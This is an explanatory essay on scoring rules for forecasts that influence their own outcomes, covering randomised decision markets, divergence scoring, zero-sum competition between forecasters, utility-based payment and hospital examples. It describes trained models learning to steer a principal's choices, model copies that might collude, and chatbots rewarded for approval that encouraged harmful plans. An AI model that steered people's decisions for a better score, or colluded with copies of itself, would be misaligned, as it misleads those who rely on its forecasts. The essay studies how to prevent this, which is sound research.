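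Suppose the company runs campaign A by default, and switches to B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. If the report is honest, the company keeps A and the loss is 0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both makes the company switch to B and lowers the loss to 0.21, even though both forecasts are wrong and B's true chance is only 0.25. If the company decides by coin flip a third of the time and otherwise follows its rule, the false report still has the lower loss, about 0.22 against 0.24.

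Neither theorem covers every way of paying a forecaster. A principal can go beyond an ordinary score for one forecaster by trying to estimate the divergence term and paying only for that, or by making several forecasters compete.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues found a remedy in 2011 that combines random choice with a correction to the payment. The principal reads the forecasts and gives each action a a probability dₐ, which may be small but not zero. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, observes the outcome, and divides the score by the probability of the action it drew. If Lₐ is the expected loss of the forecast for action a, the overall expected loss is

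$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{L_a}{d_a} = \sum_a L_a$$

Because the probabilities cancel, the forecaster faces the same expected loss as if the principal tried every action and scored every forecast. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice.

In the campaign example, let the company run the campaign with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other one 10 per cent of the time:

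| How the company chooses and pays | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss if reporting 0.2 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs the campaign with the higher forecast | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Chooses 90/10, ordinary score | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Chooses 90/10, score divided by probability | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Randomising alone reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. With the division, the forecaster loses 0.09 by lying, the square of the 0.3 by which it misstates A's chances. The same cancellation removes the incentive to lie to the company that runs A by default.

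*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those it rarely marks. The principal doesn't have to announce the probability of each action beforehand. It can read the forecasts, give every action a probability above zero, and adjust the payment to match, as long as the forecaster expects it to do so.

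A decision market of this type needs some randomness. Chen and colleagues prove that if the principal ever gives an action zero probability, no payment rule makes honesty the only best report, for the same reason as in the two-forecaster argument. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they are too fragile to be much use because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can bring the excluded action back.

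Random choice also matters for a model with no incentive to steer. Suppose a model trained on past records starts with forecasts of 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The company runs B every time, so the records never contain a result for A, and the mistaken forecast for A is never corrected. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every action always has some chance of being chosen, and the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, one round of retraining gives the correct forecast for every action and further retraining doesn't change it. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model able to represent the truth. This kind of training treats the outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't need the division.

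### The price of randomising

This correction requires the principal to sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. Giving campaign B a 10 per cent chance of being chosen lowers the company's overall chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. The manager in the hiring example would have to risk employing the slower developer just to keep the forecasts honest, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". The correction works only if the forecaster believes the company will abide by the draw. If the forecaster expects the company to redraw until it gets the campaign with the higher forecast, while still dividing by 0.9, lying reduces the forecaster's expected loss from 0.278 to 0.208.

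The losses from randomising are easier to accept when decisions are small and frequent. If calls were cheap and the subscription company skipped a random 5 per cent of those it wanted to make, it would lose about two renewals per hundred customers. Many firms already do much the same with holdout groups, but a government can't sensibly decide at random whether to fight a pandemic.

Smaller probabilities make bad actions rarer but make the payments vary more. If the company gives B a 10 per cent chance, the standard deviation of an honest forecaster's loss on one decision is about 0.84, nearly twice the average. With a 1 per cent chance, it is about 2.8, more than six times the average. Hudson notes that a model trained this way needs more and more data as the probabilities shrink. Chen and colleagues show that if a principal lets the probability of any action come arbitrarily close to zero,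 there is no limit to what it might have to pay.

A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each option. Suppose the largest payment before dividing by the probability is $1,000 and the company can afford to pay $20,000. Each campaign then needs at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. With two campaigns, the favourite can have a 95 per cent chance. With twenty, the company has to choose completely at random, and the forecasts no longer influence the choice. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that moves the risk from whoever runs the market to a third party but doesn't remove it. The proofs also assume that forecasters don't mind risk.

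The principal must also know how likely it is to choose each option. Suppose the company believes that it runs the less promising campaign 10 per cent of the time but really does so only 5 per cent of the time, because the marketing director sometimes overrules the draw. An honest report then has an expected loss of 0.358. Reporting just under 0.25 for A makes the company favour B and has an expected loss of 0.354, so the forecaster again does better by lying. Boeken and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate of the correctly weighted score would be enough, but they don't know whether one exists.

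This method suits automated decisions better than decisions made in meetings, because software that makes the draw can record the exact probability. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated such a system in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. Several learning agents with different information forecast the results of actions and learned from scores that were strictly proper for decisions.

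Sometimes a principal can test an action without fully committing to it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives the general requirement that the report must not change the distribution of whatever it is scored against. A stand-in for the outcome would meet this requirement if the principal fixed it before reading the report. For example, the company could run both campaigns in a few small towns, regardless of the forecasts, and score the forecaster on those results. It could then always run the better-looking campaign nationally, but the forecaster would have been rewarded for honest forecasts of the small-town results, not the national ones.

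### Actions that are too coarse, and other routes

All of this assumes that the list of actions captures everything people do in response to the forecast. "Call the customer" might mean five minutes or an hour, and a manager may put more effort into a customer with a good forecast. Suppose that after a call the chance of renewal is 0.6 + 0.2c, where c is the forecast for customers who get a call. The honest forecast is 75 per cent. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is about 83 per cent, which leads to a renewal rate of about 77 per cent. Dividing the score by the probability of a call doesn't change this, because it only removes the incentive to influence whether managers call, and here the forecast affects how they handle the call.

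The company could list short and long calls as separate actions. If a forecast affects several things, such as the length of the call and the size of a discount, it must be conditional on all of them together. Three call lengths and four discounts make twelve combinations. A finer list makes the method more accurate but also harder to carry out, because each combination needs its own forecast and its own minimum probability. Boeken and colleagues' theory covers only separate, countable actions, and they leave continuous ones for future work.

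Forecasts can also affect the outcome without influencing the decision-maker. Suppose a regulator asks for the chance of a bank run with and without a public guarantee of deposits, and a newspaper prints both numbers. Depositors react to what they read, so the chance of a run depends on the forecast even after the regulator has acted. Keeping the numbers confidential would prevent this for as long as nobody leaks them. Conditioning the forecasts on the depositors' behavior as well would also prevent it, but a regulator who wants to know whether most depositors will withdraw their money has little use for a forecast of what happens to the bank if they do.

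## Can a scoring rule pay for accuracy alone?

Conditional forecasts don't remove the entropy term, the part of the expected loss that rewards steering. In the campaign example, the forecaster lied about campaign A because campaign B was easier to predict.

A principal could remove the motive to steer outcomes by paying only for the divergence term, which measures accuracy. But this term depends on the probability of renewal, which can't be observed from a single customer who either renews or leaves. The principal can either estimate the entropy term from many outcomes and subtract it, or compare forecasters on the same outcome so that the entropy term cancels.

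### Subtracting the outcome's own unpredictability

Boeken and colleagues take the first route, which amounts to *divergence scoring*. Suppose the company gives n similar customers the same forecast p, and a share ȳ of them renew. For the Brier score, the forecaster's penalty is

$$\hat D = (\bar y - p)^2 - \frac{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}{n-1}$$

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed renewal rate. On average it overstates the forecaster's error, because renewal rates in small groups vary by chance. If the true probability is 0.60, a group of ten customers will have exactly six renewals only about a quarter of the time. Chance adds f(1 − f)/n to the expected squared gap, where f is the true probability. The second part estimates this amount. It divides by n − 1 instead of n because outcomes scatter slightly less around their own average than around the true probability.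 Subtracting it makes the expected penalty exactly (p − f)², the divergence term.

With two customers, the formula reduces to (p − y₁)(p − y₂), the product of the two errors. A forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if both renew, 0.64 if both leave, and −0.16 if one renews and the other leaves. The Brier score squares each error, so chance variation always adds to the loss. Here the two errors belong to different customers, and the chance variation averages out. For a larger group, the penalty is the average of this product over all pairs of customers.

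In the renewal example, f = 0.36 + 0.4p, so the expected penalty is (0.6p − 0.36)². It is zero at the honest forecast of 0.60 and 0.0144 at 0.80, the forecast with the best Brier score. The forecaster still influences the customers, and may know exactly how, but making them more predictable does not lower its expected penalty.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this works whenever a true forecast exists, however noisy the estimate is. Unlike dividing the score by the probability of the action, it doesn't require the list of actions to capture everything people do. In the example where managers put more effort into calls with good forecasts, the best forecast falls from 83 per cent to 75, the true forecast. But the method can't produce a true forecast where none exists, and it doesn't favour one when there are several. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all have an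 expected penalty of zero.

For conditional forecasts, the company calculates a separate penalty for each action it took, then averages the penalties, weighted by the number of outcomes. Suppose the company that runs campaign A unless the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4 can run its chosen campaign in several separate towns. Reporting 0.4 for both campaigns improved the Brier loss, but under divergence scoring it raises the expected penalty from zero to 0.0225, because B's true chance is 0.25. This scoring doesn't require the company to randomise.

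### What the subtraction costs

Divergence scoring needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same action. With one yes-or-no outcome, the expected value of any payment is a weighted average of the payment for yes and the payment for no. For a given forecast, that average is linear in f, so no payment formula can make it equal (p − f)², which is quadratic. Divergence scoring therefore can't be used for one-off events such as an election or the failure of a particular bank.

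The problem is worse for the logarithmic score, because no fixed number of outcomes gives an unbiased estimate of its divergence. The divergence contains the logarithm of f, but the expected value of a payment based on n outcomes can contain only powers of f up to the nth. Boeken and colleagues provide an unbiased estimate for the energy score, a strictly proper rule for numerical outcomes such as revenue. Their estimate uses the average distance between pairs of outcomes to measure how unpredictable they are.

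Penalties are also very noisy in small groups. With ten customers, an honest forecaster's penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.036, more than twice the expected penalty for exaggerating to 0.80. With a hundred customers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.003. Boeken and colleagues simulated samples of 2 to 46 outcomes and confirmed that their estimator was right on average, while simpler versions that plug in the observed rates were biased in small samples. The noise would slow learning for a model trained on the penalties, but it doesn't change which forecast is best in expectation.

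The outcomes must be independent too. If a competitor's price cut can make many customers leave at once, the expected product of two errors is (p − f)² plus the covariance, which measures how much the outcomes move together. A forecaster who could make customers react less similarly would get a better score without being more accurate.

The biggest drawback may be that the subtraction removes the reward for telling customers apart, which the company wants to keep. Take the two equal groups of customers from earlier, those who used the software in the past month and those who didn't. If everyone gets a forecast of 0.5, the groups renew at 56 and 44 per cent, or 50 per cent overall. A company that pools everyone with the same forecast would calculate an expected penalty of zero. An honest forecaster who separates the groups, at 60 and 40 per cent, also gets zero. The second forecaster has the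 better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.25, because the entropy term is smaller for someone who knows more about each customer.

The company can restore some of this reward by sorting customers into groups before it sees the forecasts. The uninformative forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.0036. But a forecaster who discovers a sign of loyalty that the company hadn't thought of would still earn nothing for using it.

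The method also doesn't penalize lies about untaken actions. In the original campaign example, a forecaster who reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B gets campaign B chosen. The expected penalty is zero, the same as for honesty, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying but doesn't lose either. A slight personal preference for campaign B would be enough to make the forecaster lie. In a 2026 talk, Boeken likewise describes the method as strictly proper for the actions taken and merely proper for the rest. If every action has some chance of being taken, honesty is strictly best for all of them.

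### Paying for the margin over a rival

Hudson takes the second route and pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With n forecasters and an ordinary strictly proper score s, forecaster i receives

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_j)$$

These payments always add up to zero, so the forecasters are in *zero-sum competition*. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's expected penalty is

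$$\big[(p_1-f)^2+f(1-f)\big]-\big[(p_2-f)^2+f(1-f)\big]=(p_1-f)^2-(p_2-f)^2$$

Both forecasters face the same outcome, so the entropy term cancels. The method needs only one outcome, so it can be used for one-off events.

The rival's error still depends on f, though, and a forecaster who can move f might use this. Suppose the company shows its managers one forecast of the renewal rate and hides a rival's honest forecast of 0.60. With an influence of 0.4, the first forecaster's expected penalty is 0.20(p − 0.6)², so it does best by reporting 0.60. If the influence were 0.6, the expected penalty would be −0.20(p − 0.6)². The first forecaster could then report 1 and raise the renewal rate to 84 per cent. It would be wrong by 16 points and its rival by 24, so it would gain by making its rival wrong even though it has no incentive to make customers predictable.

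Hudson applies the payment to conditional forecasts, which avoid this problem when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action chosen. If a rival has given the correct probability for every action, changing the action can't make the rival wrong.

### How competition finds the best action

Hudson's main theorem assumes at least two forecasters who all know the true probabilities for every action. The principal can have any consistent preferences over outcomes. It considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, and takes the action whose forecast it likes best. An earlier version of the paper calls this decision rule "optimistic".

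The theorem states that it is an equilibrium for every forecaster to report honestly, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that action. They have no incentive to lie about the other actions.

With two forecasters, the proof goes roughly as follows:

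- Either forecaster can get exactly zero by copying the other. Since the payments add up to zero, both expect zero in any equilibrium.
- Suppose one forecaster makes an action look better than the best action really is, and the principal takes it. The other can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the principal looks only at the higher forecast. It would then expect more than zero, so this can't be an equilibrium.
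- Suppose instead that one forecaster understates the best action. The other can report the truth about it, which gets it chosen, and again expects more than zero.

In the campaign example, suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The company runs B, and both expect a score of zero. If one of them switches to the true 0.5 for A, the company runs A, and the honest forecaster expects to outscore its rival by 0.09, the square of the rival's error. The lie that helped a lone forecaster therefore fails against a rival with the same knowledge.

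A principal that doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts could average them all instead. Hudson proves the same result for this case, provided there are only two forecasters and the principal's preferences satisfy a standard condition met by anyone who maximises expected utility. With more forecasters, averaging can fail. If five of six falsely report that campaign A has no chance, and honestly give B 25 per cent, the sixth can raise A's average to at most 17 per cent and lower B's to at least 21, so it can't get A chosen and nobody can profit by exposing the error. The principal can solve this by believing one forecaster at random and taking the action that forecaster rates highest, because an honest sixth forecaster would then sometimes get A chosen and beat the others.

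Competition limits lies about untaken actions but doesn't rule them out. Suppose one forecaster falsely gives B no chance of success. Its rival could report slightly more than 0.5 for B, get B chosen, and be scored against the liar. Under the Brier score, the rival wouldn't quite gain from this, because both forecasts would be wrong by about 25 points. Under the logarithmic score, the rival would gain, because the liar would face an unlimited penalty if B succeeded.

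Hudson also considers a principal that always picks an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. In theory this makes honesty about every action strictly best, but in practice tiny errors would create disagreements everywhere, and the choice would be close to random. It is more practical to randomise among a few acceptable actions, which makes honesty about those actions strictly best under some mild conditions on how the principal randomises. Unlike under the correction by Chen and colleagues, the principal never has to take a terrible action.

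The principal can also handle a long list of actions. It can ask what would happen if it limited its search to each half of the list, keep the better half, and repeat. A thousand options take about ten rounds, and Hudson proves that the forecasters stay honest throughout. If its actions are too coarse, the company could therefore list many call lengths and discount sizes.

### Are other scoring rules possible?

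Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and achieves the guarantee above for any preferences the principal might have, it must be a zero-sum rule of this form, apart from an amount that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The theorem doesn't rule out divergence scoring, because it covers only payments calculated from the reports, the action and one outcome, while divergence scoring compares several outcomes with each other. But divergence scoring guarantees less, since a lone forecaster can get the worse campaign chosen without losing any payment. Boeken and colleagues name Hudson's method as another way around their own impossibility theorem.

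Ordinary forecasting contests are competitive, but they can still discourage honest forecasts. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Witkowski and colleagues that a winner-take-all prize pushes forecasts towards extremes. An entrant who needs to come first may prefer a bold forecast to an honest one, whereas Hudson's rule rewards the whole margin rather than just first place. *WOMAC* (2025) attributes the problem more to noisy outcomes than to competition itself, and proposes scoring entrants against an estimate of the underlying truth built from the experts' own predictions.

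### Training models against each other

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences read the forecasts and was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Training passed gradients through the principal's choice, so an ordinary forecaster would learn to influence that choice.

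One group of models trained this way without competition. A second group competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In a third group, each model produced two slightly different forecasts through *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and the two forecasts competed against each other.

Without competition, the models were the most accurate about whichever action the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving at about the same time. Errors reinforced themselves because once a forecast for some action was bad, training pushed the model to keep the principal away from that action and discouraged corrections that would make the action more attractive. With either form of competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and the principal's utility kept rising to a higher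 level.

The first result partly follows from the algebra. If the principal takes action a with probability dₐ, the model trains on

$$\sum_a d_a\,(L_a-\tilde L_a)$$

where Lₐ is its own loss for that action and L̃ₐ is the frozen copy's. A change in dₐ affects this sum in proportion to Lₐ − L̃ₐ, which is zero when the forecasts are identical. Only the ordinary learning signal remains, as with a stop-gradient on the principal's choice.

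In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient. The dropout version removed steering faster and more completely, and left the principal better off. Its advantage was statistically significant over the stop-gradient but not over the identical copy, which is odd because the stop-gradient and the identical copy are nearly the same calculation. Both explanations offered for dropout's advantage are untested. The published paper speculates that small disagreements between forecasts reward the more accurate model for getting its action chosen, which helps training move away from steering. The earlier version suggested that the principal simply tried a wider range of actions.

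Using the Brier score, averaging the forecasts, adding more rivals and training first on historical data made no major difference to the results. But these experiments used small models in an invented world, and neither competition nor divergence scoring seems to have been tested yet with real customers or large language models.

### Rivals who know different things

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose the informed forecaster in the campaign example faces a rival who knows nothing and always reports 0.5. The rival's Brier loss is always 0.25, so subtracting it leaves the informed forecaster with the same incentives as an ordinary Brier score. If the company averages the two forecasts, the informed forecaster can get B chosen by reporting 0.2 for A. It then expects to beat its rival by 0.0625, whereas an honest report would give it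 no expected advantage.

More generally, a forecaster gains by steering the principal towards actions it understands better than its rivals do. An advantage of competition over divergence scoring is that it rewards a forecaster for discovering a new sign of customer loyalty, but the same discovery also gives the forecaster a reason to steer.

Hudson reported to the project's funders that extending the theorem to private information was the only planned result the project didn't achieve, and that a solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions. Hudson is less worried about this when the rivals are two versions of one model, and points out that disagreement didn't lead to dishonesty in the experiments. But those disagreements came from dropout, which is random and doesn't give one forecaster lasting knowledge that its rival lacks, so the experiments are weak evidence about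 two companies with different data.

Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but they may not behave as independent rivals. During training, the update treats the frozen copy's forecast as a constant. A capable model that chose its own forecasts might instead reason that its copy will report whatever it reports. Every report would then earn zero, and the model would have no reason to prefer the honest one. Copies also share their mistakes. If both wrongly believe that campaign A has a 20 per cent chance, the company runs B, and competition between the copies does not correct the error.

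Collusion to raise scores is a fairly small problem, because the total payment is always zero and the forecasters as a group can't increase it. Each member could also profit by breaking an agreement to lie. Hudson's earlier version shows that cooperation can even help when a principal averages many forecasts, since the honest forecasters can band together against a liar. Collusion for other purposes is the danger, because two forecasters who both want campaign B can agree to understate A without either losing money.

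A single biased forecaster has a harder time steering the choice when its rival is honest. If the rival reports 0.5 for A, and the company uses the most favourable forecast for each campaign, the biased forecaster can get B chosen only by reporting more than 0.5 for B. That lowers its expected score by at least 0.0625, so it will lie only if it gains more than that from B being chosen. Under divergence scoring, the same forecaster working alone could get B chosen without lowering its expected score.

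*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* considers how a principal could use reports from a forecaster who benefits from the decision. Suppose someone proposes a plan, reports its chance of success, and gains the equivalent of 0.04 in Brier score if the company approves it. The company wants only plans with at least a 50 per cent chance. If it sets the bar at a reported 70 per cent, a proposer whose plan has a 50 per cent chance would lose 0.04 in score by exaggerating enough to pass, which cancels the gain from approval. Only proposers with better plans benefit from clearing the bar, so the company approves the right plans even though many of the reports are false. To set the bar, the company has to know how much approval is worth to the proposer, and anyone who reads the reports as probabilities will still be misled.

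## When should an objective reward the outcome itself?

The remedies so far try to stop forecasters from benefiting from their influence on outcomes. But some forecasts are useful only because they change the outcome. A collision alarm works when the driver brakes and avoids the predicted crash. School districts in the United States similarly use scores to find pupils who may not graduate. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that if a score correctly identifies such a pupil and the school's help works, the forecast will look wrong. Perdomo considers this kind of influence desirable.

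### What performative optimality counts

The best argument for performative optimality is that it judges a model by what happens once people use it. A forecast may come true and still do badly by that standard, and a firm that checked only whether its forecasts came true would miss this. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can be right on average about every group anyone checks, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have a performative risk at least as high as that of every alternative.

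However, performative risk takes account of consequences only through the loss. If the loss is squared error, preventing a crash matters only if it makes outcomes easier to predict. Suppose a car has a 90 per cent chance of crashing without a warning and a 5 per cent chance with one. If the alarm sounds whenever the forecast is above 10 per cent, a forecast just above 10 per cent gets the best Brier score, and the driver is warned. If the alarm sounds only above 70 per cent, the best forecast is exactly 70 per cent, as in the earlier hospital example, and the driver gets no warning. The threshold therefore determines whether rewarding accuracy protects the driver, and the severity of a crash has no effect.

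Rewarding the system for avoided crashes would fix this, but if that were its only reward, it would sound the alarm constantly until drivers switched it off. So the developer also has to penalize false alarms.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Honest forecasts can also lead to bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

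Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, with radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival is still 60 per cent in the first group but only 20 per cent in the second. The new policy therefore halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours.

The model would look better than before on the hospital's usual check. Medical researchers often measure a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. If the hospital retrains the model, the new version will correctly forecast 20 per cent for the second group, and the average Brier loss will fall from 0.24 to 0.20 because the deaths have become easier to predict.

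Conversely, a model can score worse because it helps patients. Suppose it identifies one group with a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack and another, equally large, with a 10 per cent risk. Doctors treat the first group and reduce its risk to 12 per cent. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found that harmful models with a rising AUC didn't require extreme numbers. Their theory covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. In that case, they prove that if the same forecasts match outcomes both before and after deployment, the model has been useless for choosing treatments. Either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only where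 treatment has no effect. This doesn't make every true forecast useless, since a forecaster can allow for the new treatment in advance and be right only after deployment.

They recommend testing the model's effect on patients directly. A hospital could give randomly selected doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, similarly propose judging a model for public services by whether it improves on what the organisation does now. One of their examples is a system for reducing jail stays before trial, which its developers compared with the courts' existing rule for setting priorities.

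### Paying the forecaster for the result

A principal that cares about the outcome can use a *utility score*, which pays the forecaster according to the principal's utility, the value the principal places on what happens after it acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares this to giving an expert shares in the project. The expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, the principal follows the recommendation, and the shares pay out according to how well the project does.

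In the earlier example of two marketing campaigns, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, but the Brier score rewards a forecaster for getting B chosen. If the company instead pays the forecaster $1 for a success and nothing for a failure, the forecaster expects $0.50 from A and $0.25 from B. The forecaster then has an incentive to get A chosen, which is also the campaign the company wants to run.

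The forecast can still be badly wrong. Reporting 0.9 or 0.3 for A also gets A chosen, and the expected payment is $0.50 either way. The company will run the right campaign, but it can't use the forecast to plan how much stock to order.

Boeken and colleagues tighten the forecast by adding a small payment for accuracy. Let U be the principal's utility and S′ a strictly proper score, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a is the action that looks best according to the forecasts, Fₐ the forecast for it, and y the outcome, the forecaster receives

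$$U(a,y)+\Delta\,S'(F_a,y)$$

The principal must choose a Δ smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. A forecaster who leads the principal to a worse action then loses more than Δ in utility, and the accuracy payment can't make up the loss because it never exceeds Δ. Among forecasts that lead to the best action, the one that honestly predicts its outcome earns the most.

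In the campaign example the gap is 0.25, so the company could set Δ to 0.2 and let S′ be 1 minus the Brier loss:

| Report for A and B | Campaign run | Accuracy score alone | Utility alone | Combined payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | A | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.650 |
| 0.9 and 0.25 | A | 0.590 | 0.50 | 0.618 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 0.813 | 0.25 | 0.413 |

The honest report earns the highest combined payment, but that payment still doesn't require an accurate forecast for B. Reporting 0.4 for B would earn just as much, because the company never runs B.

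### How much the gap matters

When the outcome is yes-or-no and the company only wants a yes, it doesn't need to know the gap. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest selling shares to the expert at rising prices. Each share pays $1 if the campaign succeeds, and m shares cost m²/2 dollars. An expert who believes the chance of success is q does best by buying exactly q shares, so the purchase reveals the forecast. The expected profit is q²/2, or $0.125 for A and about $0.03 for B, so the expert also recommends the better campaign. This contract is equivalent to paying half a dollar for success and subtracting half the Brier loss. The reward for success is just large enough to remove the incentive to recommend campaigns that predictably fail.

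With more than two outcomes, rising prices reveal only the expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule that always favours the best action can't also strictly reward honesty about anything else in the forecast for that action, such as the probability of one particular outcome.

The subscription company can run into this when it chooses between two offers. Under the first, half the customers renew at $100 and half leave, so the average revenue is $50. Under the second, every customer moves to a $49 plan. If the company pays the forecaster the revenue plus up to $10 for accuracy, an honest forecaster expects to earn $57.50 from the first offer and $59 from the second. It would recommend the worse offer because its outcome is certain. If the accuracy payment is at most 90 cents, which is less than the $1 difference in average revenue, the forecaster expects $50.68 from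 the first offer and $49.90 from the second, so it prefers the first.

The main weakness of the bounded payment is that the company has to know that no two actions are nearly tied before it asks which one is better. If the gap is small, the accuracy payment has to be even smaller, and may not be worth the effort of a careful forecast. A company that paid 1 per cent of these amounts would be offering less than a cent per customer for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues suggest using the method for dramatic choices, such as a risky operation or a bold campaign.

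The method also assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, as is the case with conditional forecasts. But in the original renewal example, managers give more attention to customers with higher scores, so the score itself affects whether they renew. A payment for renewals combined with an equally weighted Brier score would favour a forecast of 100 per cent, although only 76 per cent of the customers would then renew.

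### Separating the model from the goal

A principal can also keep the goal out of the forecaster's payment. Kim and Perdomo propose learning how each decision affects each person's outcome, and choosing the objective afterwards. In their setting, which they call *outcome performativity*, a decision may change the outcome of the person it concerns, but not that person's recorded features or anyone else's outcome.

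In the earlier example of the subscription company, a $50 call adds only $40 of expected revenue, so a manager who wants profit shouldn't make it, but one who wants as many renewals as possible, or only a low Brier loss, should. If a call's cost falls to $30, the profit-seeking manager should call too. None of these changes requires a new model, and anyone can see which goal the company has chosen. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single model of manageable size can support decisions nearly as good as the best from a chosen set of decision rules, for every objective in a collection, even if the objectives contradict each other. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports a similar experimental result, in which one model served either accuracy or a preferred outcome depending on the decision rule, and warns that deliberate steering of this kind raises ethical concerns.

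Like a holdout group, Kim and Perdomo's learning algorithm depends on random assignment. It assumes that the firm assigns every decision at random while collecting data, and then records the outcome. The algorithm looks for a goal and a decision rule for which the model's predicted loss differs from the loss in the data, corrects the model, and repeats.

Random data aren't enough if the model is too simple. Suppose calls raise the renewal rate of new customers from 40 to 60 per cent, but annoy long-standing customers and lower their rate from 60 to 40. If the groups are equally large, a model that adds up the separate effects of "new customer" and "call" will forecast 50 per cent for everyone. Managers can't use that forecast to decide whom to call, whatever their goal.

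The assumption that decisions affect only one person also fails for this company, where a call to one customer makes another wait.

### Whose utility?

All these methods require someone to define a good outcome. A utility score aligns the forecaster with whoever defines it, which may be bad for everyone else. Suppose a customer gets only $20 of value from a $100 software subscription. Calling the customer costs the company $10 and raises the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, so on average the company gains $30 and the customer loses $32. A forecaster with a share of the company's profit would recommend the call.

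Even a well-meaning principal may reward the wrong outcome. Renewals can rise because the software has improved or because the company has hidden the cancel button. The chatbots that learned to encourage harmful plans were rewarded for user approval, an outcome their developers had used as a proxy for helpfulness. Accuracy is a narrower goal, but a principal can check a forecast against what happened without first deciding what everyone should want.

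De Unánue and Sobrino argue that choosing the objective is a political decision that belongs to the people with a stake in it, not to technicians. Giving those people a say is easier in a public service than in a private company, whose customers can usually only leave. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) considers asking users directly. When a model can't be right about everybody, its developers could give more weight to the users who benefit most from a correct prediction. Users would then have a reason to exaggerate their benefit, so the paper proposes an auction during training that makes honest answers worthwhile. But bids also depend on how much money people have, and the users with the most at stake may not be able to pay.

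When a hospital says that it chooses treatments to maximise survival, the goal may still be a bad one, but patients can object to it, and a randomised trial can test whether the hospital achieves it. When a forecaster steers people because its errors are smaller when they are predictable, nobody has chosen which outcomes it steers them towards. In the radiotherapy example, withdrawing an effective treatment lowers the Brier loss that an honest forecaster can reach. In the heart attack example, giving an effective treatment lowers that loss too, from 0.15 to about 0.10. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would favour both policies, although the first shortens patients' lives and the second protects them.
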